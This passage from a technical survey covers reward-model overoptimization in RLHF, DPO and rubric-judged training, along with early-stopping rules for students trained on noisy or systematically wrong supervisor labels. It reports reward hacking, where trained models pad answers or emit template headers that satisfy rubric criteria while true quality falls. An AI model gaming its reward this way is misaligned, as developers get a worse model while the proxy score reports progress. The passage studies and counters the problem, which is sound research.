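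Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Training them on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The student's size made surprisingly little difference. A student with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

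KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence. Best-of-*n* came close to that limit, while three common training algorithms fell well short. A safe KL divergence for one method may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

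### Errors that slow progress and errors that reverse it

Optimizing against an imperfect reward model doesn't always make the true reward decline. If the model gives every response one point too many, it still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest score does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses an example like this to argue that the effect of the errors depends on how they relate to the responses that optimization favours. It also cites theoretical work in which the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

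Random errors make the gains smaller without reversing them. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings an average gold gain of

$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, each extra point of proxy reward adds two thirds of a point of gold reward, however far optimization goes. The student's gold reward therefore rises more slowly than its proxy reward but never falls.

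The errors can explain a decline only if they grow as the student's responses change. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learned to favor longer answers because they were usually better in its training data. Favoring length works until the student writes answers longer than any in that data. After that, extra length raises only the proxy reward. The researchers think such errors account for most of *β*. Systematic errors are therefore the main danger, as they are with labels, but here they may be hard to notice until training has moved the student toward responses where they occur.

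### The KL penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with KL penalties of different strengths. A stronger penalty made both the KL divergence and the gold reward level off sooner. But at any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. They therefore compare the penalty to early stopping, since a penalized student ends up about where an unpenalized one would have if its training had stopped earlier. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

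In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) raise the possible objection that a student partway through training may not yet have the highest reward available at its KL divergence, and that a fully trained student with a suitable penalty might do better. Gao and colleagues got higher proxy rewards in their penalized runs but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the extra optimization only widened the gap between the two.

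Unlike ordinary weight decay, the KL penalty pulls a pretrained student toward its starting point, but the trainer still has to choose the penalty's strength. In the example with padded answers, the best strength is about 1/3. A trainer who sees only the proxy reward has no reason to choose 1/3 over 1/8, which gives twice the proxy reward but a much worse student.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

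Some methods skip the reward model and train the student directly on pairs of responses. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which rests on the formula for *π*(*y*) above. Rearranging that formula gives

$$r(y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \lambda \log Z$$

so any student implies a reward for each response, based on how much more likely the response has become. DPO adjusts the student until these implied rewards agree with people's choices. The term with *Z* is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when DPO compares them.

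Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts. They used students with 1, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters and tried seven penalty strengths for each. The gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the student's summary to the one in the dataset.

Quality rose and then fell with all three methods. In most runs with weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter student performed best within the first quarter of a single epoch, then got worse as its KL divergence kept growing. As in Burns and colleagues' reward-modeling runs, the decline began before the student had seen any pair twice.

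Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm the rise and fall but are not enough to distinguish the two formulas.

Among students of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied rewards was clearly related to the quality of the summaries, so these statistics were little help in detecting a decline in quality.

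Rafailov and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the fact that very different students can minimize the loss. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and one person preferred A to B while another preferred B to A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B have changed in probability by the same factor. A student that gives each of them 50% meets this condition, but so does one that gives nearly all its probability to C, which nobody judged. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three methods shifted probability toward sequences that weren't in the data.

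Larger students were less prone to decline, and the largest showed little or none when trained with IPO, a method that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of an ever larger one. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that student size hardly mattered. A likely reason for the difference is that the student also serves as the reward model in these methods, and larger reward models were more robust in both studies. Smaller students relied more on simple features such as length, but length wasn't the only weakness, because correcting for it didn't prevent the decline.

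### Rubrics and hidden criteria

Many developers now use a language model as the judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response to each question. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge considers satisfied. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 students this way on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the student on a separate benchmark and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its answers. Claude's grade was the gold score. Claude cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, so they didn't use it for training.

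On the medical benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter student's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On the science benchmark, the gold score peaked near step 200 and had fallen by about 22 points by step 600. Late in training, the student's answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. Criteria such as "well-organized" appear in many rubrics, so a template that satisfies them earns reward on almost every question.

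A judge that was too strict or too lenient by a constant amount couldn't make one score fall while the other rose. Claude might have become less accurate as the answers changed, but the templates suggest the decline was real.

To make such shortcuts less rewarding, the researchers hid a random part of each rubric at every step. All the student's answers to a question faced the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. A template that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing extra when that criterion is hidden, while an answer that is better in many ways does well whichever criteria remain. The results for the 8-billion-parameter student were:

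| Task | Criteria hidden | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Hiding criteria mainly reduced the decline after the peak. It hardly changed the peak itself on the medical task and raised it by about two points on the science task. Even with half of the criteria hidden, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. Oracle stopping, which ends training at the peak, would have helped more on the science task. The ordinary run peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late average of the best run with hidden criteria.

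Hiding 60% of the medical criteria gave a late average of 27.7%, slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Rubrics also tend to contain redundant criteria. If two criteria reward the same thing and the method hides each one independently in half of the steps, at least one of them is still active in three quarters of the steps. Hiding similar criteria together solves this, and it raised the late averages further, by 0.8 points on the medical task and 1.5 on the science task.

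These smaller differences are uncertain because almost every figure comes from a single run. The researchers repeated only one run with half of the criteria hidden, for a student with 4 billion parameters on the medical task, and the late averages were 23.1% and 26.2%. That gap is larger than any of the medical gains in the table, but much smaller than the seven-point gain in science.

### Combining several reward models

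If reward models make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates may still get an accurate score from the others. In the example with padded answers, suppose one of five reward models gives the padded answer a 2 and the other four correctly give it −1. The average score is −0.4 and the lowest is −1, so the student no longer gains from padding. If all five give it a 2, the average and the lowest score are both 2, and the student still gains from padding.

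Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models that differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning. They treated a gold reward model as the truth and reversed 25% of its comparisons at random to imitate disagreement among people. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

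With best-of-*n*, the two cautious methods showed no decline up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats, while the plain average declined when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods alone reduced the decline over 3,000 steps but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably limited the student's improvement.

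These experiments can't show whether the peak disappeared or only moved beyond the range that Coste and colleagues tested. Eisenstein and colleagues give a reason to expect a limit to how much ensembles help. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times on human preferences. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining were more robust than ensembles whose members shared it, and both were better than a single model. But students still exploited errors that every member shared. Students trained to write factual summaries made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and those trained as assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

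Theory supports this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that if the members' errors average out to zero, training on an ensemble approaches training on the gold reward as the ensemble grows. Adding members does not remove the errors they share, so an ensemble gives no protection against those errors when training runs too long.

### Retraining the reward model

A reward model becomes unreliable partly because the student's responses drift away from the ones it learned from. Developers can collect comparisons of the new responses and retrain it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by supposing that a student covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and that *α* and *β* stay the same. Adding up the stages gives

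$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Setting the slope to zero shows that the peak is then *k* times as far out and *k* times as high. Retraining would delay the decline but not prevent it. Gao and colleagues didn't test the formula, and they expected it to fail when the stages became very short.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of retraining with a small student and a gold reward model in place of people. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergences. The best method trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the student from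 its original parameters.

The gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained in the fourth. This doesn't directly test the forecast, which assumes that the student continues from where it stopped and that each stage is short. When Wolf and colleagues let the student continue, it had already trained well past its peak, and training on the new reward models couldn't reverse the decline. Its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting the next round from a mixture of older and newer parameters worked better, but the students that had deteriorated most still didn't recover. Stopping in time therefore still matters when a better reward model is coming, unless the developer is willing to restart from the original student.

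New comparisons are also expensive. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update a small part of the reward model after every training step without new human labels. They give the reward model access to the student's internal activations and train it on pairs of the student's highest- and lowest-scoring responses. With Llama 3 8B as the student, this raised the win rate on a standard chat benchmark from 30.2% to 38.2%, and the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data from 72.3% to 78.6%. However, the pairs come from the reward model's own scores, so a response that it consistently overrates could become the preferred example. Huang and colleagues compared finished students and didn't track a gold reward during training, so the method may have moved the peak in gold reward, removed it, or only produced a better student at the point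 where they stopped.

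## Stopping rules that use only the supervisor's labels

Oracle stopping improved the student in most of the experiments so far, but it requires the true answers. A developer without them still has a record of the training run and the supervisor's labels, some of which can be held out of training. Whether these are enough to pick a good checkpoint depends mainly on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes.

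### When held-out labels are enough

Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and errs at random with probability *ε*. A student with true accuracy *a* matches the supervisor's label when both are right, which has probability (1 − *ε*)*a*, or when both are wrong, which has probability *ε*(1 − *a*). Its measured accuracy on held-out labels is the sum:

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,a$$

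If *ε* is 0.2, checkpoints with true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.85 score 0.74 and 0.71 against the supervisor's labels. The better checkpoint still scores higher, as it does for any *ε* below 0.5.

Random errors make the checkpoints harder to tell apart. The gap of five points shrinks to three when *ε* is 0.2, and would shrink to one if *ε* were 0.4. The number of held-out labels needed to detect a given difference grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*ε*)<sup>2</sup>, so the developer needs nearly three times as many labels as with true labels when *ε* is 0.2, and 25 times as many when it is 0.4.

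Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, extend the formula to more than two classes. If wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, the ranking stays correct as long as the true label is more common than each wrong one. With ten classes, this holds until 90% of the labels are wrong. Toner and Storkey also prove that evenly spread errors are the only kind for which selecting by held-out labels finds the best model in every possible set of models.

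Student errors that differ from the supervisor's can reverse a ranking based on the supervisor's labels. Suppose the supervisor calls 40% of cats dogs, 40% of dogs horses and 40% of horses cats. Student A is right about 80% of the images, and its wrong answers are always labels the supervisor never gives to that animal, such as "horse" for a cat. It matches 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the supervisor's labels. Student B is right about 70% of the images, but it confuses the same pairs in the same direction as the supervisor, so it matches 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. Student B would score higher on held-out supervisor labels even though student A is more accurate.

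*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that noisy validation labels are reliable when the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class. The errors in the animal example meet this condition, so the guarantee can't cover every pair of students.

### Why it often works for neural networks

Toner and Storkey expected held-out noisy labels to do badly outside the evenly spread case, and then found that they usually did well. They trained image classifiers on ten noisy datasets with six loss functions each, and stopped when accuracy on noisy validation labels had not improved for ten epochs. These are some of the results with cross-entropy:

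| Data and errors | Stopped on noisy labels | Stopped on true labels | No early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 80% of labels redrawn at random | 88.4% | 88.3% | 34.2% |
| Clothing images, 60% redrawn at random | 83.2% | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% of labels in some classes changed to a similar class | 83.6% | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| Handwritten characters, some labels replaced by a linear classifier's answers | 91.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |

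Stopping on noisy labels matched stopping on true labels in 93% of the 60 settings, and it beat training to the end in 75%. The 93% figure slightly overstates the agreement, because it counts two results as a match whenever their uncertainty ranges overlap. For example, with one loss function on the handwritten characters, stopping on noisy labels averaged 53.9% and stopping on true labels averaged 75.1%, but the noisy-label results varied so much between runs that the ranges overlapped.

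On CIFAR-10 with labels swapped between similar classes, training to the end beat both kinds of early stopping for all six losses. Early stopping probably ended training too soon, because it waited only ten epochs for an improvement. Toner and Storkey warn that accuracy sometimes falls and then rises again, so a rule with a short wait can miss a second, higher peak. The flawed validation labels can't be the main reason, since using true labels hardly did better.

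They attribute the good results to the way networks learn. A network's various confusions, such as cats for dogs and cats for horses, tend to become rarest at about the same epoch. True accuracy and accuracy on the noisy labels then both peak at that epoch, whichever confusions the supervisor makes most often. Decision trees don't behave this way. On an artificial dataset with about 42% of the labels shifted to the next class, the tree depth with the highest accuracy on the noisy labels had a true accuracy 18 points below that of the best depth. For a neural network trained on the same data, the two peaks nearly coincided.

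These stopping rules work only if the most common label for each input is still the correct one, a condition Toner and Storkey call class-preserving noise. When they raised the error rate past the point where this condition fails, stopping based on noisy labels almost immediately became worse than stopping based on true labels.

### When the student can predict the errors

A model used as a supervisor often breaks the condition that its most common label for each question is correct. If it always gives the same answer to a given question, then its most common label is wrong on every question it gets wrong. Held-out labels can still help decide when to stop training if the student can't predict which questions the supervisor gets wrong, because the errors are then effectively random to the student.

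Toner and Storkey's analysis includes errors that are likelier on some inputs than on others. With two classes, measured accuracy becomes

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,a - 2\,\text{Cov}(g, \varepsilon_x)$$

where *ε<sub>x</sub>* is the chance that the supervisor errs on input *x*, *ε* is its average, and *g* is the chance that the student is right on that input. The covariance is negative if the student tends to be wrong where the supervisor is wrong, so copying raises the measured score. Take a supervisor that is 70% accurate and always makes the same mistakes. For a perfect copy, the first two terms give 0.58, the covariance is −0.21, and the measured accuracy is 1.00.

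On a yes-or-no test, each extra error that the student copies lowers its true accuracy and raises its accuracy measured against the supervisor's labels by the same amount. The student in the earlier 100-item example was right on 78 items and agreed with its supervisor on 80. If it goes on to copy the supervisor completely, its measured accuracy rises from 80% to 100% while its true accuracy falls from 78% to 70%. A rule that stops training only when measured accuracy falls would let this training continue. This probably explains much of why Burns and colleagues' students recovered 10 percentage points less of the performance gap with stopping based on held-out weak labels than with oracle stopping.

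Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, found a similar failure with labels from simple sources such as keyword rules, which tend to err in predictable ways. They trained a language model, RoBERTa, on eight English datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment and finding names. They tested five methods designed for flawed labels, and chose each method's settings and stopping time using either correct labels or more labels from the same rules. Every method clearly beat the rules it had learned from when the researchers made these choices with correct labels. When they used rule-made labels instead, the methods barely beat the rules and did no better than with randomly chosen settings.

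This test used the validation labels to choose settings such as the learning rate as well as when to stop, so it doesn't isolate the effect of stopping. Still, it suggests that Toner and Storkey's results depend on errors that are at least partly random. A small number of correct labels restored most of the benefit.

Many studies of noisy labels report only the best accuracy during training or the average over the last few epochs, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing when to stop with noisy validation labels instead of true ones. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) also reports the accuracy at the epoch that noisy validation labels would have chosen, and the difference between this and the best accuracy measures that loss.

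### The two-worlds argument

A more ingenious rule might use other features of the training run to detect copying. There is a general limit on what any such rule can do. Imagine two worlds with the same inputs, the same supervisor labels and the same random choices in training, so that the training run is identical too. At step 500, the student agrees with the supervisor on 80 of 100 yes-or-no test items, and those 80 answers are right in both worlds. By step 2,000 it agrees on all 100. The worlds differ only in who was right about the 20 disputed items:

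| | Supervisor right on disputed items | Supervisor wrong on disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy at step 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Student's accuracy at step 2,000 | 100% | 80% |

A rule that uses only inputs, labels and the training run must stop at the same step in both worlds. Whichever of these two checkpoints it chooses, it loses 20 points in one of the worlds. Choosing by coin toss would lose 10 points on average in each world, and any other odds would lose more than that in one of them.

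Knowing the supervisor's overall accuracy rules out some possibilities about which labels are wrong, but not all of them. Suppose the supervisor is known to be 90% accurate on 100 items. The student at first disputes two groups of ten items, then adopts the supervisor's answers on group X, and finally adopts them on group Y. If the supervisor is wrong about group X, the student's accuracy goes from 90% to 80% and back to 90%. If the supervisor is wrong about group Y, it goes from 90% to 100% and back to 90%. The middle checkpoint could therefore be the worst or the best of the three, and the supervisor's labels and overall accuracy don't show which.

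Stopping rules can still work in practice, but each one needs an assumption that excludes some of these worlds. If the supervisor's errors are random, for instance, a student can't learn to repeat them on new questions, so rising agreement with the supervisor on held-out items must come from more correct answers. Toner and Storkey also acknowledge that an assumption is needed, citing the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method is best for every possible problem.

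A developer could also assume that a pretrained student's early answers are more trustworthy than its later ones. EleutherAI's account of pretraining gives some reason to believe this, but in the first world the assumption would lead the developer to stop training too early.

### Watching for unstable predictions

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose a rule called Label Wave that needs no held-out labels. It relies on how often the student changes its mind about the training examples:

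1. After each epoch, record the student's predicted label for every training example.
2. Count the predictions that differ from those of the previous epoch.
3. Average this count over the last few epochs to smooth it.
4. Save a checkpoint whenever the average reaches a new low, and stop once it has gone a set number of checks without doing so.

The final choice is the last checkpoint saved, where predictions were most stable. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, predictions became more stable while the student learned the task, then less stable as it began to fit wrong labels. Fitting those labels also disturbed its answers on correctly labelled examples. In one run, after the best epoch, the share of correctly labelled examples that the student got right eight epochs in a row fell to half or less. Much later, when the student had memorized most of the labels, its predictions stabilized again.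 Label Wave therefore looks for the first low point in prediction changes and ignores the later stable period.

Here is how it compared with held-out noisy labels on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong:

| Stopping method | Random errors | Errors that depend on the image |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of training data held out | 78.9% | 77.4% |
| 10% held out | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| Label Wave | 81.6% | 80.5% |
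| Best checkpoint (oracle stopping) | 81.8% | 80.9% |

Part of Label Wave's gain comes from training on all the data instead of setting some aside. When only 5% was held out and the errors were random, the advantage ranged from 0.2 to 2.0 points across seven training methods. When Yuan and colleagues calculated both measures on the same subset of images, Label Wave's ranking of checkpoints still followed true accuracy more closely.

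The rule stayed within one percentage point of the best checkpoint's accuracy in every reported setting, including several network designs, error rates from 10% to 80%, and a small text classifier. On a version of CIFAR-10 with real human errors, in which people had mislabelled about 40% of the images, it reached 76.0%, compared with 76.2% for the best checkpoint. The exact gaps are somewhat uncertain, because in two settings the rule's reported accuracy is higher than the best checkpoint's, which is impossible if both figures come from the same runs.

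Label Wave relies on the assumption that wrong labels conflict with what the student has already learned, so fitting them makes its predictions unstable. Yuan and colleagues say the rule doesn't apply when there are few or no wrong labels, or when strong regularization prevents this instability, and that early stopping may be unnecessary in those cases.

A systematic error could be more troublesome, because a student may learn it without any such disturbance. In the earlier two-component example, the student learns the truth quickly and the supervisor's error slowly, and both coefficients change less at each step. A rule that waits for the changes to grow again would never stop training, so the student would copy the whole error. Yuan and colleagues tested image-dependent errors and human mistakes, which are harder tests than random errors, but they didn't test labels from a weaker model,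 whose mistakes a student might learn in this gradual way.

### Stopping at a predicted loss

Another approach is to calculate in advance what the training loss should be when the student has learned the truth but hasn't begun to memorize wrong labels. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) does this with the gambler's loss, which gives the student an extra output for declining to answer. If the student gives the label a probability of *f<sub>y</sub>* and the extra output a probability of *f*<sub>0</sub>, its loss is

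$$-\log\left(f_y + \frac{f_0}{\lambda}\right)$$

where *λ* is a number greater than 1 and no larger than the number of classes. A student that gives the label only 0.1 would have an ordinary cross-entropy of 2.30. If it also puts 0.8 on declining and *λ* is 4, its loss is 1.20, so it has less reason to memorize a label that it finds implausible.

If a share *a* of the labels is correct and the errors are random, the loss should level off for a while at

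$$-a\log a - (1-a)\log(1-a) + (1-a)\log(\lambda - 1)$$

and the rule stops training there. With ten classes and *λ* close to 10, this is almost exactly the cross-entropy of a student that knows every true answer and how often the labels are wrong, but not which ones. To get below that, the student has to memorize individual errors. If half of the labels are wrong, the predicted level is about 1.79.

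On handwritten digits with half of the labels wrong, the rule stopped training after about 18 epochs, with an accuracy of 98.0%. Stopping on a validation set of 6,000 images took about 115 epochs and gave an accuracy of 79.7%. On film reviews with 20% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 65.3% with the rule and 59.6% with a validation set.

The validation method seems to have worked unusually badly in this comparison. With 80% of the digit labels wrong, it ran for 117 epochs and reached 21.1% accuracy, about the same as training to convergence. Toner and Storkey's version reached 88.4% on the same digits with a similar amount of noise. The new rule reached 93.5%, so it may well be better, but probably by less than the roughly 70-point gap here.

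The formula requires the share of wrong labels. If the developer believes that 20% are wrong, the rule stops training when the loss reaches about 0.94. But if 30% are actually wrong, the loss levels off at about 1.27 and falls further only as the student memorizes errors, so training stops too late.

The formula also assumes that wrong labels are spread evenly and can't be predicted from the input. A student that learns its supervisor's systematic errors can fall below the predicted loss without memorizing anything. It can also reach that loss with a mix of correct answers and copied errors, since both lower the loss equally. In the example with groups X and Y, the developer knew the error rate and still couldn't tell which checkpoint was best.

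### Calculating a stopping time from the inputs

Some kinds of regression have stopping rules with mathematical guarantees. In *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013) studied students that learn each component of the labels at its own fixed speed, like the linear students described earlier. They assumed that each label equals the truth plus random noise with mean zero and a known size *σ*.

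Let *n* be the number of training examples, *t* the training time and *ψ<sub>i</sub>* the learning speed of component *i*, which the developer can calculate from the training inputs. The student has learned roughly

$$N(t) = \sum_i \min(1, \psi_i t)$$

components by time *t*. After rearrangement, Raskutti and colleagues' rule is to stop just before

$$\frac{\sigma^2 N(t)}{n} > \frac{1}{4e^2\,t}$$

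The left side estimates how much random noise the student has fitted, which grows during training, while the right side tracks a bound on how much of the truth it has yet to learn, which shrinks. If the assumptions hold, the error at this stopping time falls with more data as fast as any method can guarantee, apart from a constant factor. In simulations, the rule compared well with stopping on held-out data, especially with larger samples.

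The rule uses the inputs, the learning rate and *σ*, but not the labels. As in the two-worlds argument, it therefore gives the same stopping time whether the supervisor's systematic mistakes are large, small or absent.

More data can then lead the student to copy more of the supervisor's error. Suppose the labels in the two-component example also contain random noise with a variance of 1. With 1,000 examples, the rule stops at about *t* = 27, when the student has copied 0.07 of the supervisor's error of 0.3. With 100,000 examples, it stops at about *t* = 1,700, when the student has copied nearly all of it. Longer training is appropriate for random noise, which averages out over more examples, but the supervisor's systematic error does not.

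If the supervisor is a model whose labels have no random noise, *σ* is zero and the rule never stops training. The labels then look clean, and training to convergence produces an exact copy of the supervisor, including its mistakes.

*Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (Averyanov, 2020) presents a later rule that also needs no validation set. Unlike the earlier rule, it uses the labels. It follows the minimum discrepancy principle, which stops training when the remaining error on the training labels has fallen to about the level expected from noise. But it too treats whatever is predictable in the labels as the truth, so it would not protect a student from the supervisor's predictable mistakes.

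### An optimal stopping time that depends on the answer

Guarantees are harder to obtain for classification, even when the errors are random. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) studies a linear student that must separate two overlapping, bell-shaped clouds of points. Each training label is flipped with the same probability, which is below one half. The student has at least as many features as training examples, so with enough training it can fit every label, including the flipped ones.

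They proved that stopping at the right time is minimax optimal: for the kinds of data they consider, no method can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor. If the variance of the *k*-th feature direction falls as *k*<sup>−2</sup>, the stopped student's excess error over the best possible classifier falls as *n*<sup>−2/3</sup>, where *n* is the number of examples, so 1,000 times as many examples cut it about 100-fold.

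A student that fits every label can do far worse. If the number of features grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of examples, the student's excess error is at least of order 1/log *n*. Increasing *n* from a thousand to a million only halves this lower bound.

The optimal stopping time is the first step at which the student's weight vector is at least four times as long as the best possible classifier's. Calculating it requires knowing the length of that classifier's weight vector. Buna and colleagues describe their finding as an existence result, not a ready-to-use algorithm. They note that existing data-dependent stopping rules are best understood in regression, where training and testing use the same loss. Here the student trains on a logistic loss, but the goal is to minimize classification errors.

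For this particular problem, a developer could still use a large enough held-out set of flipped labels to rank the checkpoints correctly. This works because the flips are random, so the student's error rate on flipped labels rises linearly with its error rate on true ones, as in the formula for yes-or-no questions. However, Buna and colleagues don't prove that stopping this way achieves the optimal rate.

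## Stopping rules that bring in other evidence

One correct answer can rule out possibilities that the supervisor's labels leave open. In the two-worlds argument, the correct answer to any of the 20 disputed questions would show which world the developer is in. Real cases require more correct answers, because a supervisor is usually right about some disputed questions and wrong about others.

### A small set of trusted answers

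Suppose two checkpoints give different answers to 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions. The earlier checkpoint is right on 6% of all the questions and the later one on the other 4%, so the earlier one is two points more accurate. To measure the gap, the developer scores each question 1 if only the earlier checkpoint is right, −1 if only the later one is, and 0 otherwise. The scores average 0.02, with a variance of 0.10 − 0.02², or about 0.0996. With *n* questions, the standard error of the average is

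$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0996}{n}}$$

With about 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.01, so the gap equals two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical evidence. But the measured gap will fall short of that threshold about half the time. The developer needs about 2,000 questions for an 80% chance of passing it.

A developer can choose a checkpoint with less certainty than that. Picking the one with the higher score will select the better checkpoint about 98% of the time with 1,000 questions, 84% with 250 and 74% with 100. A wrong choice lowers accuracy by only two points.

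The developer also doesn't need the true answer to every question. When both checkpoints give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the true answer can't affect the comparison. The developer can run both on 1,000 unlabelled questions and get the true answers only for the 100 or so on which they differ. Testing each checkpoint on separate questions would take about 3,200 labelled questions per checkpoint to get the same standard error, assuming around 80% accuracy.

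Halving the accuracy difference to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed. In Burns and colleagues' language tasks, stopping based on weak labels instead of true ones lowered performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 10 points. If the ceiling is 10 points of accuracy above the supervisor, that loss equals one point of accuracy, and detecting it at two standard errors takes about 4,000 questions. A collapse is much easier to detect. The 174 problems that Shafayat and colleagues set aside were too few to reliably detect a two-point difference, but enough to show when accuracy stopped rising and collapsed.

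### Choosing a checkpoint or training on the answers

The developer could train on the trusted answers instead of using them only to choose a checkpoint. Choosing a checkpoint can't produce a better model than the best one in the run, which is a serious limit when the student learns part of the truth and part of the supervisor's error at the same speed. Training on the trusted answers can correct the error directly.

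Zhu and colleagues studied labels from keyword rules and similar sources, and found that training on the correct labels was more efficient than keeping them for validation. It also removed most of the advantage of the special methods for flawed labels. This held even with five correct labels per class. However, the tasks were fairly simple, such as judging sentiment, and pretraining had already prepared the model well for them. A few correct labels may teach a student much less about a harder task.

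A developer who trains on trusted answers still needs to hold some out of training. The student can memorize the answers it trains on, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to when to stop.

### Reusing a stopping time from another task

When true answers to the target questions are unavailable, a developer could find the best stopping time on a task with known answers and use it for the target task. In theory, this works only if the student learns what one task requires about as fast as it learns what the other requires.

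In the earlier two-component example, the truth is on a component with a speed of 1, and the best time to stop is about *t* = 5. Suppose a second task has the same supervisor error, but its truth is on a component with a speed of 0.1. The best time to stop is then about *t* = 32, which gives a squared error of 0.008. If training stopped at *t* = 5, the student would have learned only 39% of the truth, and its squared error would be 0.37, about four times the supervisor's. The size of the supervisor's error affects the best time much less. Cutting it from 0.3 to 0.03 in the original task moves the best time only from about 5 to 7.

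A stopping time set on easy questions may be too short for hard ones, which probably depend more on patterns that the student learns late. Copying can also be harder to detect on easy questions. Suppose the supervisor is right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. A student that starts with perfect accuracy and ends up copying the supervisor completely loses 5 percentage points on the easy questions and 40 on the hard ones.

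Experiments partly support reusing a stopping point under similar conditions. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on several sets of mathematics problems. Gao and colleagues found that students of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so a stopping point based on KL divergence may carry over between students better than one based on step count. But models trained on majority answers collapsed at very different times.

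The best time to stop a single run can differ between kinds of prompts. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained students with a reward model designed to resist hacking. As judged by GPT-4, the students' responses to two sets of prompts that mostly tested helpfulness held up throughout training, but their responses to prompts that tested harmlessness got worse late in training. A developer who watched only the helpfulness prompts would have seen no reason to stop.

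### Disagreement and second supervisors

Another idea is to train several students on the same labels from different random starting points and stop when they begin to disagree. Disagreement could reveal when they start memorizing random errors, since each student may generalize from those errors differently. The method works badly for systematic errors, because every student can learn the same wrong rule, and students that copy the supervisor perfectly agree on every question.

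A second supervisor with different errors is more useful. The developer trains the student on the first supervisor's labels and tests each checkpoint against the second's. If *g* is the student's error and *e*<sub>2</sub> is the second supervisor's, the average squared distance between the student and the second supervisor's labels is

$$\|g\|^2 + \|e_2\|^2 - 2\langle g, e_2\rangle$$

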